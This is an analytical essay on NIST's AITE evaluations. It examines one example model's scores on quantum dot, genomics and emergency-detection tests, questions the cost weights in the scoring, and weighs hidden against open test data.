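By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* gave figures for only one system, an unnamed "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Overview* describes it as an open-source model from fall 2025, so its scores show little about the best models of late 2026. It scored 0.27 on the quantum dot test, with a margin from 0.24 to 0.30. A program that ignored the images and always answered one third for each state would have scored 0.22 at worst.

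The model may still read many of the diagrams correctly but be overconfident. If it always named one state with complete certainty, a score of 0.27 would mean it was right about 60% of the time, while naming states at random would score 0.44. NIST could settle the question by publishing the share of correct answers next to the score.

### Genes and emergencies

The genomics test has 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data from difficult regions of the genome. Each comes with a list of variants, places where a person's DNA supposedly differs from a reference. The model has to decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST (2026) scores the model by averaging the share of faulty lists it accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects.

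Lower scores are better, and a model that gives the same answer every time scores 0.5. The example model scored 0.561, with a margin from 0.549 to 0.572, too far from 0.5 to be chance. Something in the images or lists affects its answers, but in the wrong direction, as with the GenAI detector that ranked AI summaries below human ones. Reversing every answer would improve its score to 0.439, which is still poor.

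For the public safety test, NIST took frames from scripted videos, mostly filmed from a distance. The model sees three frames in order and decides whether they show an emergency. There are 3,000 such sets. The score is a weighted sum of the share of emergencies missed and the share of false alarms:

$$C = P_{\text{miss}} + \beta\,P_{\text{false alarm}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\times\frac{1-P_{\text{event}}}{P_{\text{event}}}$$

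The test plan by NIST (2026) sets the cost of a miss at 1, the cost of a false alarm at 20 and the chance of an emergency at 1%. That makes $\beta$ equal to 20 × 99, or 1,980, so a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model scored 0.069, so it must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies.

This would be a remarkable result for a model that did so badly on the other two tests, but the plan may have the two costs the wrong way round. NIST describes the cost of a false alarm as a dispatcher's time to look at some pictures, and the cost of a miss as a dispatcher not hearing of an emergency, so it is odd that the plan sets the first at 20 times the second. If they are reversed, and NIST used the intended costs for scoring, $\beta$ is only 4.95. The same score could then include false alarms on up to 1.4% of the uneventful sets. An outsider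 can't tell which version is right without the two error rates or the data.

### Hidden data or open data?

If the test had been open, someone would probably have answered that question within days by running a model on the images, counting its mistakes and comparing the total with the official score. TREC's collections were open, so researchers outside NIST could check how many relevant documents pooling had missed.

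*QCalEval*, by Cao and Zhang (2026), is an open counterpart to the quantum dot test. It measures how well models understand plots from the calibration of quantum computers. Its scripts and scoring rules are on GitHub, so physicists can check the rules and dispute any they think are unfair. The drawback of an open test is contamination, since its contents can end up in models' training data.

Unlike a public benchmark, AITE hides its test data, so it can support the claim that a model did well on items it had no chance to memorize. AITE can also use data that no one could put in a public benchmark, such as a hospital's scans. The hospital can find out how several models perform on its scans without releasing any of them.

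Hiding the test data doesn't fully protect the results. A data provider still has its own copy, so a high score for that provider's own model would be much weaker evidence. Repeated submissions can also leak information about the data, as on any leaderboard. Commercial models pose a harder problem. If a company won't hand over its model and NIST has to send the images to the company's servers, the company can access them.

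Hidden tests also become less useful once the leading models get nearly everything right, because the remaining differences in score may be mostly due to errors in the labels, which outsiders can't check. NIST then has to collect and label new data. Scores on the new data can't be compared with the old ones unless NIST reruns the earlier models, which it can do only if it still has them. NIST can afford to replace six hundred diagrams checked by four experts, but replacing hundreds of tests would be a permanent expense.

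NIST could recover some of the benefits of openness without giving up much. It could publish a few sample items and all the error rates for each test, and let outside experts check the labels in confidence. When it replaces a test set, it could release the old one, if the data provider agrees. Researchers would then learn about mistakes, though late.

For now, the small number of tests is the greater limitation. NIST warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. A buyer who wants a model for X-rays learns almost nothing from its score on quantum dots.
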